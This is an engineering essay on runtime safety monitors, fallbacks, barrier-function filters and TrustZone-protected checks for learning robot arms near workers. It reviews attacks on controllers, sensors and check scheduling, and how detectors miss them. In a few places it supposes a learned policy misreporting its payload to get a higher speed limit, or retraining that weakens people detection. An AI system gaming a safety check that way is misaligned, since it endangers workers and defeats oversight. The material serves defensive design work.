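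The fallback doesn't have to do the learned policy's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes ambitious behaviour but its power to affect the machine depends on the runtime check. At the bench, a fallback that can only brake couldn't hand anyone a bracket, but it would be enough to enforce the virtual wall.

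The monitor needs a description of the states from which the fallback can still recover. For braking before a wall, these are the combinations of speed and distance at which the arm can stop in time. The learned policy may control the arm within these states, but the fallback must take over before the arm leaves them.

The whole set is difficult to work out in advance for an arm moving near people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* avoids this by checking one plan at a time. In every cycle, the program adds a complete braking movement to the policy's next step. If the whole sequence is safe, the arm takes the step. If not, it carries out the braking movement verified in the previous cycle. Provided the arm starts from rest, it always has a verified way to stop. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative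 Safe Behaviors* (2021) had already used a similar test, simulating each learned action and the stop that would follow it.

Switching away from learned commands can keep a robot from finishing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a learned policy lifting an open bag and spilling its contents. A filter that intervened only at the last moment prevented the spill, but it also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. Repeated switching can also undo progress. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) treats progress lost through a learned action as a debt, and the recovery controller must regain that progress before the learned controller may return. The work includes 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground with a 6,000 kg robot, supervised every 50 milliseconds.

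Blending the two controllers' commands is harder to prove safe, although it seems gentler. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that two conflicting commands can cancel each other. If the policy would pass a worker's hand on the left and the fallback on the right, an equal mixture would send the robot straight at the hand.

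### Choosing the nearest allowed command

A safety filter leaves the learned policy in control but changes each unsafe command as little as possible. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard form, which is a small optimisation problem that the program solves in every cycle:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

- x is the robot's state, such as its joint angles and speeds.
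- k(x) is the command that the policy proposes in that state, and u is the command that the filter sends instead.
- ‖u − k(x)‖ is the size of the difference between them. Squaring and halving it makes the problem easier to solve without changing the answer.
- f(x) is how the state changes when the command is zero, and g(x) is how strongly the command changes it.
- h(x) is a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside.
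- ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, which gives the change in h for a small change in each part of the state. The left side of the condition is therefore the rate at which h changes.
- α is a function that is zero at zero and always increases. A common choice is a positive constant γ times h.

The condition lets the robot approach the boundary, but more and more slowly as h shrinks. If there is always a command that meets the condition, h is called a control barrier function. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild mathematical assumptions, a controller that always meets the condition never lets the robot leave the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out anyway, the same condition drives it back.

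Suppose the command is the gripper's velocity, h is the distance to the virtual wall and γ is 2 per second. The condition then limits the speed towards the wall to twice the distance per second, or 0.24 m/s at 0.12 m. If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s along the wall and 0.3 m/s towards it, the filter keeps the 0.8 m/s and reduces the 0.3 m/s to 0.24 m/s. Scaling down the whole command to reach the same approach speed would also slow the harmless movement along the wall, to 0.64 m/s.

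This version assumes that the gripper changes speed instantly. To allow for braking, the designer can treat the arm's acceleration u as the command and choose h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left over after a full stop. The rate of change of h is −v − (v/a)u. Under full braking, u equals −a, so the two terms cancel and h stays constant. The filter therefore always has at least one permitted command. The barrier condition is closely related to the stopping rule for the virtual wall, but the filter starts slowing the arm earlier and more smoothly.

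*Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) puts a filter of this kind around a learned arm policy. In each cycle, the program converts the policy's proposed force into a velocity, tests the barrier condition, makes the smallest correction that satisfies it and passes the result to the arm's ordinary controller. The policy needs no retraining, but the filter has to stay in place because a policy behind a filter may never learn the constraint itself, as *CBF-RL* (2025) warns.

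Jäger and colleagues list several drawbacks. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the motors chatter. Constraints can also conflict. If the worker is close on one side and the wall on the other, there may be no command that satisfies both constraints within the arm's braking limits, and the solver then returns no answer. Finding a valid h for a complicated machine remains an open problem. A filter also needs the positions of obstacles, and *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) notes that one recent humanoid system got them from a headset and another assumed they were known.

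A filter needs a fallback for the cycles in which it finds no answer. Ames and colleagues note that for a single constraint without command limits, the answer is an explicit formula, which a small enclave could evaluate. With many constraints, the enclave needs a solver, and the designer must show that the solver always finishes in time. For the bench, it is probably better to start with the stopping rule with scaled speeds, backed by a protective stop. A filter becomes worth the extra code if the arm often has to move past obstacles instead of waiting for them.

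### A pendulum and a rover with protected monitors

The experiments by Nesti and colleagues are especially relevant because they put a learned controller, a monitor and a fallback on one chip with a protected boundary between them. Their paper first appeared in September 2025, and the journal version followed in 2026. Three of the seven authors work for, own shares in or sit on the board of the company that makes the hypervisor. That is a reason for some caution about the hypervisor's isolation, which the experiments did not attack directly.

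The pendulum is a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm, and the task is to keep the pole upright. The state x contains the angles of the arm and the pole and their speeds. The learned controller, a network trained in simulation with 769 adjustable parameters, runs under Linux on three processor cores. A real-time operating system on the fourth core runs the monitor and the fallback, which multiplies the error in each of the four state values by a fixed number and adds the results.

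Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combines the four measurements, x, into one index of instability, xᵀPx, where P is a four-by-four matrix fixed in advance. States with an index below 1 form an ellipsoid around the upright position, and the team chose P to make this ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping it inside the region from which the fallback can recover. When the index reaches 1, the fallback takes over. The network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1, so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly.

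For example, if only the pole's tilt mattered and the fallback could recover from 10 degrees, the index would be (tilt/10)². The fallback would take over at 10 degrees and return control at about 3 degrees. The real index also counts the speeds, so a pole at 5 degrees that is falling fast can already be over the threshold.

In Nesti and colleagues' test, a push unsettled the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. To look for errors in the ellipsoid, the team also ran simulations from points along its edge while varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5%. The fallback worked from every point they tried, though they note that such sampling can't prove it would work from all of them.

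Calculating the index never took more than 0.4 microseconds. The trip to the network and back was the slow part. Over 10,000 samples, the complete loop took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds against a budget of 4. The worst case left only about 24 microseconds, so a longer test might well exceed the budget. A late answer would not necessarily topple the pole, because the monitor also checks whether the network's output is fresh and can switch to the fallback if it isn't.

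The rover's rule is closer to what a robot arm needs. The rover drives itself down a corridor about 20 m long with two turns. The protected partition reads a laser scanner and controls the motors, while the untrusted one has the camera, the internet connection and the neural network. The check defines three zones by distance to the nearest obstacle. It caps the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. The team set the speeds by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor.

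Nesti and colleagues tested the zones in three ways:

- They replaced the network's output with a constant command near the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s and aimed it at a wall. The zones slowed it and it didn't collide.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The check triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.
- They simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands from outside, which raised their maximum from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more and entered the outer two zones, where the check reduced its speed. It reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

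The third test shows that the check limits the harm bad commands can do, whatever their cause. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not count as a proper cyberattack, since nobody tried to break out of the untrusted partition or alter the zones.

It also exposes a weakness in the design. The corridor was only about 2 m wide, so the team made the zones at the rover's sides smaller to avoid constant false stops. They justified this partly by noting that the network's own output cannot exceed 1 m/s. But that bound sits in the untrusted partition, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover stayed safe, but a protected limit shouldn't depend on the software it limits working correctly. In a bench setup, the equivalent mistake would be to shrink a safety distance because the current policy happens to move slowly.

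Neither experiment included a person for the machine to avoid. *A General Safety Framework* did, though it did not use an enclave or a hypervisor. Its program controlled a Schunk arm about 167 times a second while people stacked blocks, drove screws and assembled parts in the arm's workspace. The arm covered 93.7% of the path it would have covered with no safety program, against 55.9% for a version that had to avoid all contact. In simulations with recorded human movements, permitting low-energy contact raised the figure from about 59% to 82%, and applying the stricter limit only when the program predicted that a contact could trap a body part raised it to about 93%. For collisions that would trap a body part, the team used a force-measuring device in place of a person, and every reading stayed within the limit.

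### Testing the next state instead of the present one

The pendulum's monitor tests the pendulum's current state, not the state the proposed command will produce. A bad command could therefore carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a point beyond recovery in a single step. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this gap and write that guaranteeing stability requires predicting one step ahead. They left the prediction out because time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

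Suppose the arm is 0.12 m from the virtual wall and moving toward it at 0.87 m/s. Its braking distance is 114 mm, so a check of its present state passes. If the policy then accelerates it at 10 m/s² for one 4-millisecond cycle, the arm reaches 0.91 m/s and stops about 8 mm past the wall. With the rover's 100-millisecond cycle and a top speed of 1.0 m/s, the overshoot would be about 13 cm. A small safety margin is therefore enough for a fast check, but a slow check has to predict the motion.

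Prediction helps only as far as the model is accurate. Jäger and colleagues tested a monitor on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The monitor predicted the robot's position under the proposed command and switched to a fallback if recovery from there was not certain. In simulations that used the same equations as the monitor, the team reversed the steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. Predicting a single 50-millisecond control cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of its path in every run.

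On the real robot, the same one-cycle prediction failed in every configuration, and the largest deviation was 11.4 m. The equations left out wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting ten cycles ahead appeared to be enough in a more realistic simulation, but the real robot still broke the limit in some tests. Only a 15-cycle prediction, covering three-quarters of a second, kept the robot within the limit in every test, with a largest deviation of 0.68 m.

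All the failures at ten cycles came from the version with two fallbacks, one cautious and one faster. They happened when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. An extra fallback can therefore add a hazard, so the designer also has to verify the switches between fallbacks.

With the prediction set to 12 cycles, Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive the robot for three runs on an outdoor track. The robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path, and no recovery took much longer than a second. The monitor took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. That worst case fits easily within a 50-millisecond cycle but would overrun a 4-millisecond one.

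The team acknowledges that the number of cycles was in effect a safety margin they tuned by trial and error. They propose putting slip and delay into the equations instead. An engineer faces the same choice between tuning a margin and modeling these effects. Until tests on the actual arm confirm the model, the distance in the stopping rule needs a margin for what the model leaves out.

### When stopping is itself a hazard

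Stopping was a suitable fallback for the rover, but the pendulum's fallback had to keep balancing the pole, which falls over if the motor stops. Stopping usually suits a bench-mounted arm too, because its brakes can hold it still for as long as necessary, but it may be unsuitable depending on what the arm is holding or touching.

Suppose the arm is carrying an 8 kg casting when the check rejects a command. If the fallback cuts all power and the gripper needs power to stay closed, the casting falls. To keep the gripper shut while the arm stops, it needs either a power supply that the stop circuit doesn't interrupt or a spring that holds it closed. Braking harder than necessary may also make the casting slip from a grip that was adequate for carrying it. The fingers have to withstand a combined force from weight and braking of about 83 newtons at a deceleration of 3.33 m/s², and 112 newtons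 at 10 m/s².

Freezing is the wrong fallback when the arm has pressed a hand against the bench, because it keeps the hand trapped, and sustained pressure has the lower force limit. The fallback has to relieve the pressure, for example by backing the arm slowly along the path it has just taken. *A General Safety Framework* added a reaction of this kind in its collision tests, using a force sensor at the gripper that responded within 100 milliseconds. The fallback can also let the joints go limp so that the worker can push the arm away, but not when the gripper is holding a casting.

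Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends defining approved exits for actions that a robot may have to abandon halfway. Two standards for automated production, ISA-88 and PackML, may already define some of them, but the engineer should verify that they cover every stage. For the bench, a first version might look like this:

| Situation | First response | Way out | Response to avoid |
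|---|---|---|---|
| Empty gripper, no contact | Brake and hold | Resume when the check accepts commands again | Swerving onto an unchecked path |
| Carrying a part | Brake gently, gripper closed | Lower the part to a marked spot once people are clear | Cutting power to the gripper |
| Worker and gripper both holding the part | Hold still | Release when a separate sensor confirms the worker's grip | Pulling the part back |
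| Pressing on a body part | Relieve the pressure | Back off slowly, then hold | Freezing in place |

The fallback has to select the row without input from the learned policy, because a policy that misreports its payload could otherwise control which fallback runs. A force sensor at the wrist and a switch in the gripper can distinguish most of these cases. If their readings disagree, braking with the gripper closed is a reasonable default, as long as the force sensor shows no sustained contact.

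Every movement in the table also has to obey the limits. Lowering a casting may take several seconds, and a worker can walk up in that time, so the check must stay active and the arm must be able to pause at any point. The fallback program should be stored in protected memory with the check, and the duplicated safety controller should serve as a backup in case they fail.

The fallback should also depend on why the robot was interrupted. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, because a movement can be physically safe but no longer authorised. If a manager withdraws approval for a new policy while the arm is carrying a casting, nobody is in danger, and the fallback can finish by setting the casting down. If a person steps in front of the arm, it should stop first. Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing fallback plans by withdrawing permission at random points in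 the task and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. At the bench, some of those points should fall in the second or two when the worker and the gripper are both holding the bracket.

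## Giving the check reliable measurements in time

The rule for stopping before a virtual wall uses two measurements, the arm's speed and its distance from the wall. If either is wrong, the arm can pass the wall even if nobody has tampered with the stored limit, the comparison or the path to the motors. Suppose the arm is measured at 0.12 m from the wall and is approaching at 0.88 m/s, the fastest the rule allows at that distance. If the position reading is 50 milliseconds old, the arm is 44 mm closer than the check calculates, so it stops 44 mm beyond the wall. If the reading is current but an intruder has altered the code that decodes the joint sensors so that the check receives half the true speed, the rule also accepts 1.76 m/s, and from that speed the arm needs about 0.47 m to stop.

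Readings about people become outdated in the same way. The check also needs different defences against late readings and false ones, because a genuine reading can be too old to use.

### Getting a true reading to the check

The most direct defence is to connect the sensors to the protected side, so that ordinary software never handles a reading before the check does. Janus, an attack detector built by Longari and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, reserves the joint position and motor current sensors for TrustZone's secure world. The ordinary control code gets copies of the readings through a secure interface. This works only if the chip's access settings are right. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) lists two cases where they weren't. In one, a trusted program on Qualcomm chips could read from a sensor interface that another trusted program had opened. In the other, insecure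 settings on some NXP chips let software outside the secure world bypass TrustZone's memory protection.

Direct wiring is also awkward when the sensor sits at the far end of an arm and sends its readings over a shared bus. The alternative is to authenticate each message, as Noori and Shepherd did for an accelerometer attached to an experimental processor. Trusted start-up code configures the sensor, then locks a switch until the next reset so that only a small dedicated circuit can communicate with the sensor. The circuit encrypts each reading, numbers it and adds a tag that depends on a secret key. Ordinary software carries the packet through ordinary memory, and a special processor instruction releases the reading only if the tag is right and the number is higher than the last one. The whole process takes 51.9 microseconds, about 1.3% of a 4-millisecond cycle. It turns a 4-byte reading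 into a 24-byte packet and raised the test system's estimated power consumption from 118 to 368 milliwatts.

The numbering proves the order of the readings but not their age, as Noori and Shepherd point out. An intruder who controls the software between the sensor and the check could deliver every packet in order but a second late, and every packet would pass. The check therefore needs its own evidence of age. It could send the sensor a fresh random number with each request, refuse any answer that doesn't include it, and time the reply on a protected clock. Noori and Shepherd also exclude manipulation of the physical quantity itself. If someone shakes the accelerometer, the system still delivers the resulting readings as authentic.

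A second sensor helps with that problem, provided it can't fail in the same way as the first. Feng and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensor and flagging disagreements, after allowing for noise and timing. On a mobile robot, for example, a camera might register a sudden change of speed while the motion sensors register no acceleration. An intruder can still hide changes that fall within the allowance for noise. If the check tolerates a difference of 0.01 radians between two sensors on a joint, an intruder can shift a gripper that is 0.8 m from the joint by 8 mm without setting off an alarm.

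*ViSTR-GP* (2025) describes a more independent second measurement for a robotic assembly line. The system estimates the joint angles from the video of an overhead camera, which the robot's controller cannot influence, and compares them with the angles from the joint sensors. The camera is needed because an intruder can replay the robot's own sensor data from a normal cycle, and those readings will all be consistent with each other.

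The remaining option is to compare readings with a physical model. This works better for the arm than for the worker, because equations of motion predict quite closely how a joint will respond to a given torque, but no comparable equations predict how a person's hand will move. For people, a model can do little more than reject implausible readings, such as one from a scanner implying that someone moved half a metre in 50 milliseconds.

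### The torque comparison in Janus

Janus uses a method that roboticists developed for detecting motor failures and collisions. A joint's momentum changes only when a torque acts on it, so if the momentum changes by more or less than the known torques explain, another torque is acting. For example, without gravity, a motor torque of 10 newton-metres applied for half a second should bring a single joint with an inertia of 2 kg·m² from rest to 2.5 radians per second. If the sensors measure 3.5 radians per second, an extra torque averaging 4 newton-metres must have acted on the joint.

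For a whole arm, Longari and colleagues calculate a residual r, with one value for each joint:

r(t) = K_I [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ + Cᵀ(q, q̇)q̇ − g(q) + r) ds ]

- p is the arm's momentum, M(q)q̇, where M is the inertia matrix and q and q̇ are the measured joint angles and velocities.
- τ is the motor torque.
- Cᵀ(q, q̇)q̇ accounts for the way a moving joint affects the others, and g(q) is the torque due to gravity.
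- K_I sets how quickly the residual responds.

The residual r is the change in momentum since the start, minus the change that the known torques account for. It follows an unexplained torque τ_K according to ṙ = K_I(τ_K − r). With K_I at 10 per second, for example, the residual reaches 63% of a constant unexplained torque after 0.1 seconds and 95% after 0.3 seconds.

To expose a tampered controller, τ in the residual equation has to be the torque that an untampered controller would have commanded for the planned path. Longari and colleagues describe the residual as the gap between the torque the motors absorb and the torque they should need to follow that path, but the equation has no separate term for the path. If τ is the torque the motors actually delivered, a tampered controller could drive the arm anywhere and the residual would stay near zero, because the motion would match the torque.

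Friction and other effects missing from the model keep the residual slightly above zero even in normal operation, so the detector raises an alarm only above a threshold. Longari and colleagues tried three signals: the plain residual, a smoothed version, and the residual accumulated over the whole movement. After an alarm, the controller stops the motors and must be restarted.

### What Janus caught and missed

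Longari and colleagues simulated the attacks on an arm with two joints and two 50 kg links, each a metre long. The arm followed a straight line, a triangle, a square and an S-shape, taking ten seconds for each. They tampered with the controller in 14 ways and tested each on every path with each of the three signals, for a total of 168 combinations.

| Tampering | Alarms raised | Time to alarm | Largest deviation from the path |
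|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the position signal | 24 of 24 | 0.01–0.08 s | 2 mm |
| Abrupt offset in the position signal | 24 of 24 | 0.01–0.07 s | 2 mm |
| Random noise in the controller's output | 24 of 24 | 0.01–0.83 s | 5 mm |
| Motor torque stuck at a constant value | 24 of 24 | 0.09–0.39 s | 52 mm |
| Altered control settings | 37 of 48 | 0.06–9.38 s | 88 mm |
| Slowly growing offset in the position signal | 10 of 24 | 0.06–2.62 s | 281 mm |

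The untampered runs produced no false alarms, but this is weak evidence about everyday use because Longari and colleagues had set the thresholds so that none of these test cases would trigger one. They also recorded the motor torques of a real six-motor arm in normal operation and found residuals about a thousand times smaller than the thresholds. This is encouraging, although the thresholds were set for a different, simulated arm, and they did not test attacks on the real one.

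The detector missed the slow drifts because the residual depends on how fast the error grows, not on its size. A drift that adds a little every second produces a small, constant residual whether the arm is 5 mm or 250 mm off its path. Most of the altered settings the detector missed were on the straight line, where the joints turned slowly, but it caught the same changes within 0.13 seconds on the square. Missing changes at low speed is a problem for a cobot, which moves slowly when somebody is close.

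Longari and colleagues argue that slow drifts mainly threaten product quality and pose limited danger of physical damage. That seems to understate the danger at the handover bench, where an arm 281 mm off its path could be well past the virtual wall and pressing a worker's hand against the steel fixture. A much simpler test should catch this case. Under Janus's assumption that both the sensors and the plan are trustworthy, the secure world could stop the arm when its measured position differs from the planned one by more than, say, 20 mm. A protected wall check that reads the joint sensors directly would also stop the arm, however slowly it drifted.

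Other residual detectors also miss attacks and raise false alarms. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots under remote control, puts the detection rate of standard detectors at 35–75% for false sensor data in typical conditions, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detection rate is lower if the attacker partly knows the model. If the 5% applied to tests made once a minute, false alarms would stop the bench three times an hour on average.

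Timing also affects accuracy. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) describes a simpler residual for a surgical robot, based on predicting each joint's movement from its motor torque. The two signals were slightly misaligned in time. Aligning them reduced the spread of the residual by 54.5% to 69.7%, which allows a much tighter threshold for the same number of false alarms.

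Ordinary work at the bench could also raise false alarms. A worker who tugs on a bracket with 20 newtons, 0.8 m from a joint, adds 16 newton-metres of torque that the motors didn't supply. An 8 kg casting held at the same distance adds about 63 newton-metres of unexpected gravity torque if the robot is configured for an empty gripper. That gravity torque is also useful, because a protected program with access to the true motor torque can use it to estimate the weight in the gripper without relying on the learned policy. The program can then catch a policy that misreports its payload to get a higher speed limit.

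### Fitting the check into the control cycle

To measure the running time, Longari and colleagues exported the detector as C code and ran it on a development board with a TrustZone microcontroller. Entering the secure world took 0.004 milliseconds, the detection routine 1.396 and the return 0.008, a total of 1.408. They call the overhead of TrustZone negligible, which is fair for the 0.012 milliseconds spent switching but not for the time spent on the detection routine.

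A motor loop that runs 1,000 times a second has 1 millisecond per cycle, so the routine takes about 40% longer than a cycle. Running it only every tenth cycle cuts the average load to 14%, but on a single core the tenth cycle still finishes late. A processor twice as fast would finish the routine in about 0.7 milliseconds, leaving 0.3 for controlling the motors. But the model on the board had only two joints, and a six-joint arm needs a larger model.

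The routine fits in a 4-millisecond cycle but uses 35% of it. Longari and colleagues suggest running it only every nth cycle where the processor is short of time, although this slows detection. The table shows the effect for an arm moving at 1 m/s. The last column applies the same gaps between runs to the stopping rule for the virtual wall, with 0.12 m left and braking at 3.33 m/s².

| Check runs every | Gap between checks | Share of processor time | Distance travelled between checks | Highest safe speed 0.12 m from the wall |
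|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 4 ms | 35% | 4 mm | 0.88 m/s |
| 5th cycle | 20 ms | 7% | 20 mm | 0.83 m/s |
| 10th cycle | 40 ms | 3.5% | 40 mm | 0.77 m/s |
| 25th cycle | 100 ms | 1.4% | 100 mm | 0.62 m/s |

The distances don't include how far the arm moves while it brakes or while the residual is rising to its threshold. They also assume that the arm doesn't speed up between checks, although an intruder would have every reason to make it do so. It would be sensible to run the wall and speed rules in every cycle, since they need only a few multiplications, and the torque comparison every fifth cycle or so.

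### Trusting the plan

Longari and colleagues consider only attacks on the low-level controller and assume that the high-level controller always delivers correct targets. That assumption is reasonable for a conventional robot, because its targets come from a program that somebody wrote and tested.

A learning robot's policy could send the gripper towards the worker's palm at 2 m/s. The residual would stay near zero as long as the motors followed the plan, so a better threshold or a faster processor would not help.

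Longari and colleagues mention two ways to protect the high-level controller, but neither works well for a learning robot. The first is trusted computing, which can confirm that the controller is running the approved code. It would show that last night's policy is the one the training run produced and signed, but not whether the policy's movements are safe. The second is to run a copy of the high-level controller in simulation and compare the outputs. Given the same camera images, a copy of the policy would propose the same 2 m/s, so the comparison would show no discrepancy.

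The torque comparison is still useful when the policy's commands already pass through a fixed limit, because it can reveal interference with an approved command on its way to the motors.

### Three other protected checks

CyFence, by Longari and colleagues, also uses TrustZone but looks at a controller's output instead of the torque. Their test case was a simulated anti-lock brake, which has to keep the wheel's slip close to a stored target of 0.12. In a well-designed controller, the error shrinks at a known rate, so the output should stay inside an envelope that narrows over time:

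bounds(t) = target ± e^(−ω_n ξ t)

Here ω_n and ξ are the natural frequency and damping of the control loop, both known at design time. The secure world stores them, receives the sensor readings first, and switches to a simple backup controller if the output leaves the envelope or arrives late.

Detection took between 0.18 and 0.88 seconds, and larger tampering was detected faster. The car normally needed 62.87 m to brake from 35 to 5 m/s. An attack that changed the target slip to 0.9 lengthened this to 90.68 m, and with CyFence running the car needed 63.87 m.

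CyFence doesn't detect tampering that stays inside the envelope, but Longari and colleagues consider such tampering harmless because the brake still settles at its target. That argument depends on a single fixed, correct target. A policy that issues 50 targets a second would restart the envelope every 20 milliseconds. If ω_n ξ were 10 per second, the envelope would narrow by only 18% before the next target arrived, so it would never become tight enough to detect much tampering. CyFence also trusts sensor data that arrives over the car's network.

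Contego-TEE is closer to a check on motion commands. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan, 2019) describes three checks that the secure world makes on every command: whether the program may control that motor, whether the command suits the robot's current state, and whether commands are arriving too often. In the test, a small rover followed a line on the floor while planted code tried to switch off one of its motors. Contego-TEE replaced the false commands with correct ones, and the rover kept going. When the planted code sent a burst of requests to speed up, Contego-TEE ignored all but the first in each 200-millisecond period.

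The check added 19.6 milliseconds on average and at most 43.47 in 10,000 trials, which Hasan considers suitable for controllers that run 15 times a second or less. If a policy issued a command every 20 milliseconds, the check would sometimes take longer than the gap between commands. The rules were specific to the rover because the researchers translated them by hand from the manufacturer's control code. The check does not catch behaviour that no rule covers. A learned policy has no readable control code to translate, so only general rules, such as a top speed, would still apply after retraining.

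The program that forwards each command to the secure world for checking is part of the Linux kernel, so an intruder who controls the kernel could also bypass the check unless the motor interface belongs to the secure world.

*You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* deals with the delays by checking only some commands. On a Raspberry Pi, switching to the secure world and back took about 66 milliseconds, so a robot that sends four commands every 200 milliseconds can't have them all checked in time. The system checks a random subset each time, using game theory to make the selection hard to exploit. In the tests, a robot arm had 250 milliseconds to complete each cycle of four commands, and an attack set a wrong angle in the command that returns the arm to its starting position. When the system checked two of the four commands, detection took three cycles on average, but 1% of trials took at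 least 12 cycles (three seconds).

The first false command has an even chance of reaching the motor unchecked, and for the safety of a worker's hand, that matters more than the average. The paper's defence is that physical systems have inertia, so a drone doesn't drop to the ground at once when its propellers stop. But when a robot arm is already moving towards someone, inertia adds to the danger because it keeps the arm moving.

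The 66 milliseconds also reflect the software more than TrustZone. On a microcontroller without Linux, the switching times for Janus and CyFence add up to 0.012 milliseconds, about 5,500 times less. Even on the slower system, an alternative to random checks is to collect several commands and send them to the secure world together, which the paper leaves for future work. An arm with six joints would then need one switch per cycle instead of six.

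| System | What it verifies | Measured time | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus | Torque and motion against the plan | 1.408 ms per run | Dangerous plans; most slow drifts |
| CyFence | Controller output against an envelope; late output | 0.027 or 0.502 ms per cycle | Tampering inside the envelope; false data from the network |
| Contego-TEE | Every command against hand-written rules | 19.6 ms on average, 43.47 ms at worst | Anything the rules don't cover |
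| Selective checking | A random subset of commands against rules | About 66 ms per switch with Linux, 2 ms on a simulated microcontroller | False commands outside the subset |

### Starving the check

Untrusted software can defeat a check by keeping it from running, without altering it. Habeeb and Chen describe how easily this happens when an enclave relies on the ordinary operating system for scheduling. Without changing the enclave's code or data, the operating system can kill its process, delay the memory it requests, or never respond to a request to read a file.

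An intruder can also slow the processor. In *Demo*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) halved the clock speed of a simulated drone's computer during a flight through a factory hall. The navigation software no longer finished on time, and the drone's position error grew to more than 3 m, enough to fly it into the machinery. At half speed, Janus's routine would take 2.8 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle, leaving only 1.2 milliseconds for motor control.

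Wang and colleagues say the hardware must let the protected side control access to every device, including the one that sets the clock speed. It must also provide a secure timer that takes the processor back from untrusted software, and a clock that nobody can alter. With these in place, their system blocked attempts to lower the clock speed while critical tasks were running, and the position error stayed small.

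Interrupt priority supports the timer. *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone* (2019) explains that TrustZone can reserve the faster of two kinds of interrupt for secure devices, so a flood of ordinary interrupts can't stop the secure world from running. The check must also not wait for other software. Habeeb and Chen's programs look for a message delivered by Linux and continue if there isn't one. The researchers tested this on a drone that used a laser scanner to avoid an obstacle appearing in its path. When the path planner ran as an ordinary Linux program, killing it made the drone fail the test. When the planner and the scanner were both on the protected side, the researchers could not make the drone hit the obstacle, even by crashing Linux.

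A long secure job can still disturb the normal world's timekeeping, because a microcontroller remembers only one missed clock tick while the secure world blocks interrupts. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* gives the number of ticks lost as

lost ticks = max(0, ⌊(φ + A)/T⌋ − 1)

where A is how long the secure job runs, T is the time between ticks, φ is the time since the last tick when the job starts, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 1-millisecond ticks, Janus's 1.408 milliseconds cost nothing if the job starts early in a tick and one tick if it starts in the last 0.4 milliseconds. A check that started late in the tick 250 times a second would make the control software's clock lose a quarter of a second every second.

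In tests with two motor controllers, a single 19-millisecond interruption made one controller miss an update, and its motor strayed by up to 3.2 degrees, or about 45 mm at the end of a 0.8 m arm. Both motors behaved as if there had been no interruption once the secure world counted the ticks and corrected the non-secure side's clock before handing back the processor. This correction doesn't add processor time, so a check that is too long for the cycle still won't fit.

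If the check still doesn't run, the arm has to stop. The usual device for this is a watchdog, a timer that cuts power to the motors unless a program keeps resetting it. Feng and colleagues recommend that stop functions work even when an intruder has taken over the main controller. For a watchdog, this means that only the secure world can reset it and that it runs on its own clock, so slowing the processor doesn't slow the watchdog. The check should reset it only after completing a full comparison with fresh readings. Otherwise, a program that has lost its sensors could keep resetting the timer. The power cut must also leave the gripper closed.

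If the check runs every 4 milliseconds, a watchdog might wait 12 milliseconds before it acts. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 12 mm in that time and another 150 mm while braking. Shortening the wait to 8 milliseconds would cut the total distance by only 4 mm and make false stops more likely, so better brakes would help more.

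## Letting the robot learn behind fixed limits

With a working check, the bench's overnight training can rewrite the policy without raising the arm's top speed near a hand. The policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can change freely, and so can the arm's start time, its route outside the forbidden regions and its speed below the limit. The limits, the check, the fallback controller and the programs that measure the worker's position and the payload must stay as they were when the integrator approved them.

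The robot can be left to learn almost any way of grasping a part. But if retraining leads it to pick up a bracket by the other end, a thin edge may point towards the worker, and a thin edge can require a lower speed limit. The integrator can allow for this by setting each row of the limits table for the most dangerous way of holding the part.

Some of the fixed parts may be learned software. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed cobot that ran without fencing on a motor production line at the robot maker Neuromeka. Its slow-down and stop zones rely on a neural network that detects people and objects in laser scans. If a nightly run retrained that network along with the policy, the robot could get faster just because the network detected people less often.

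### Learning on the robot or elsewhere

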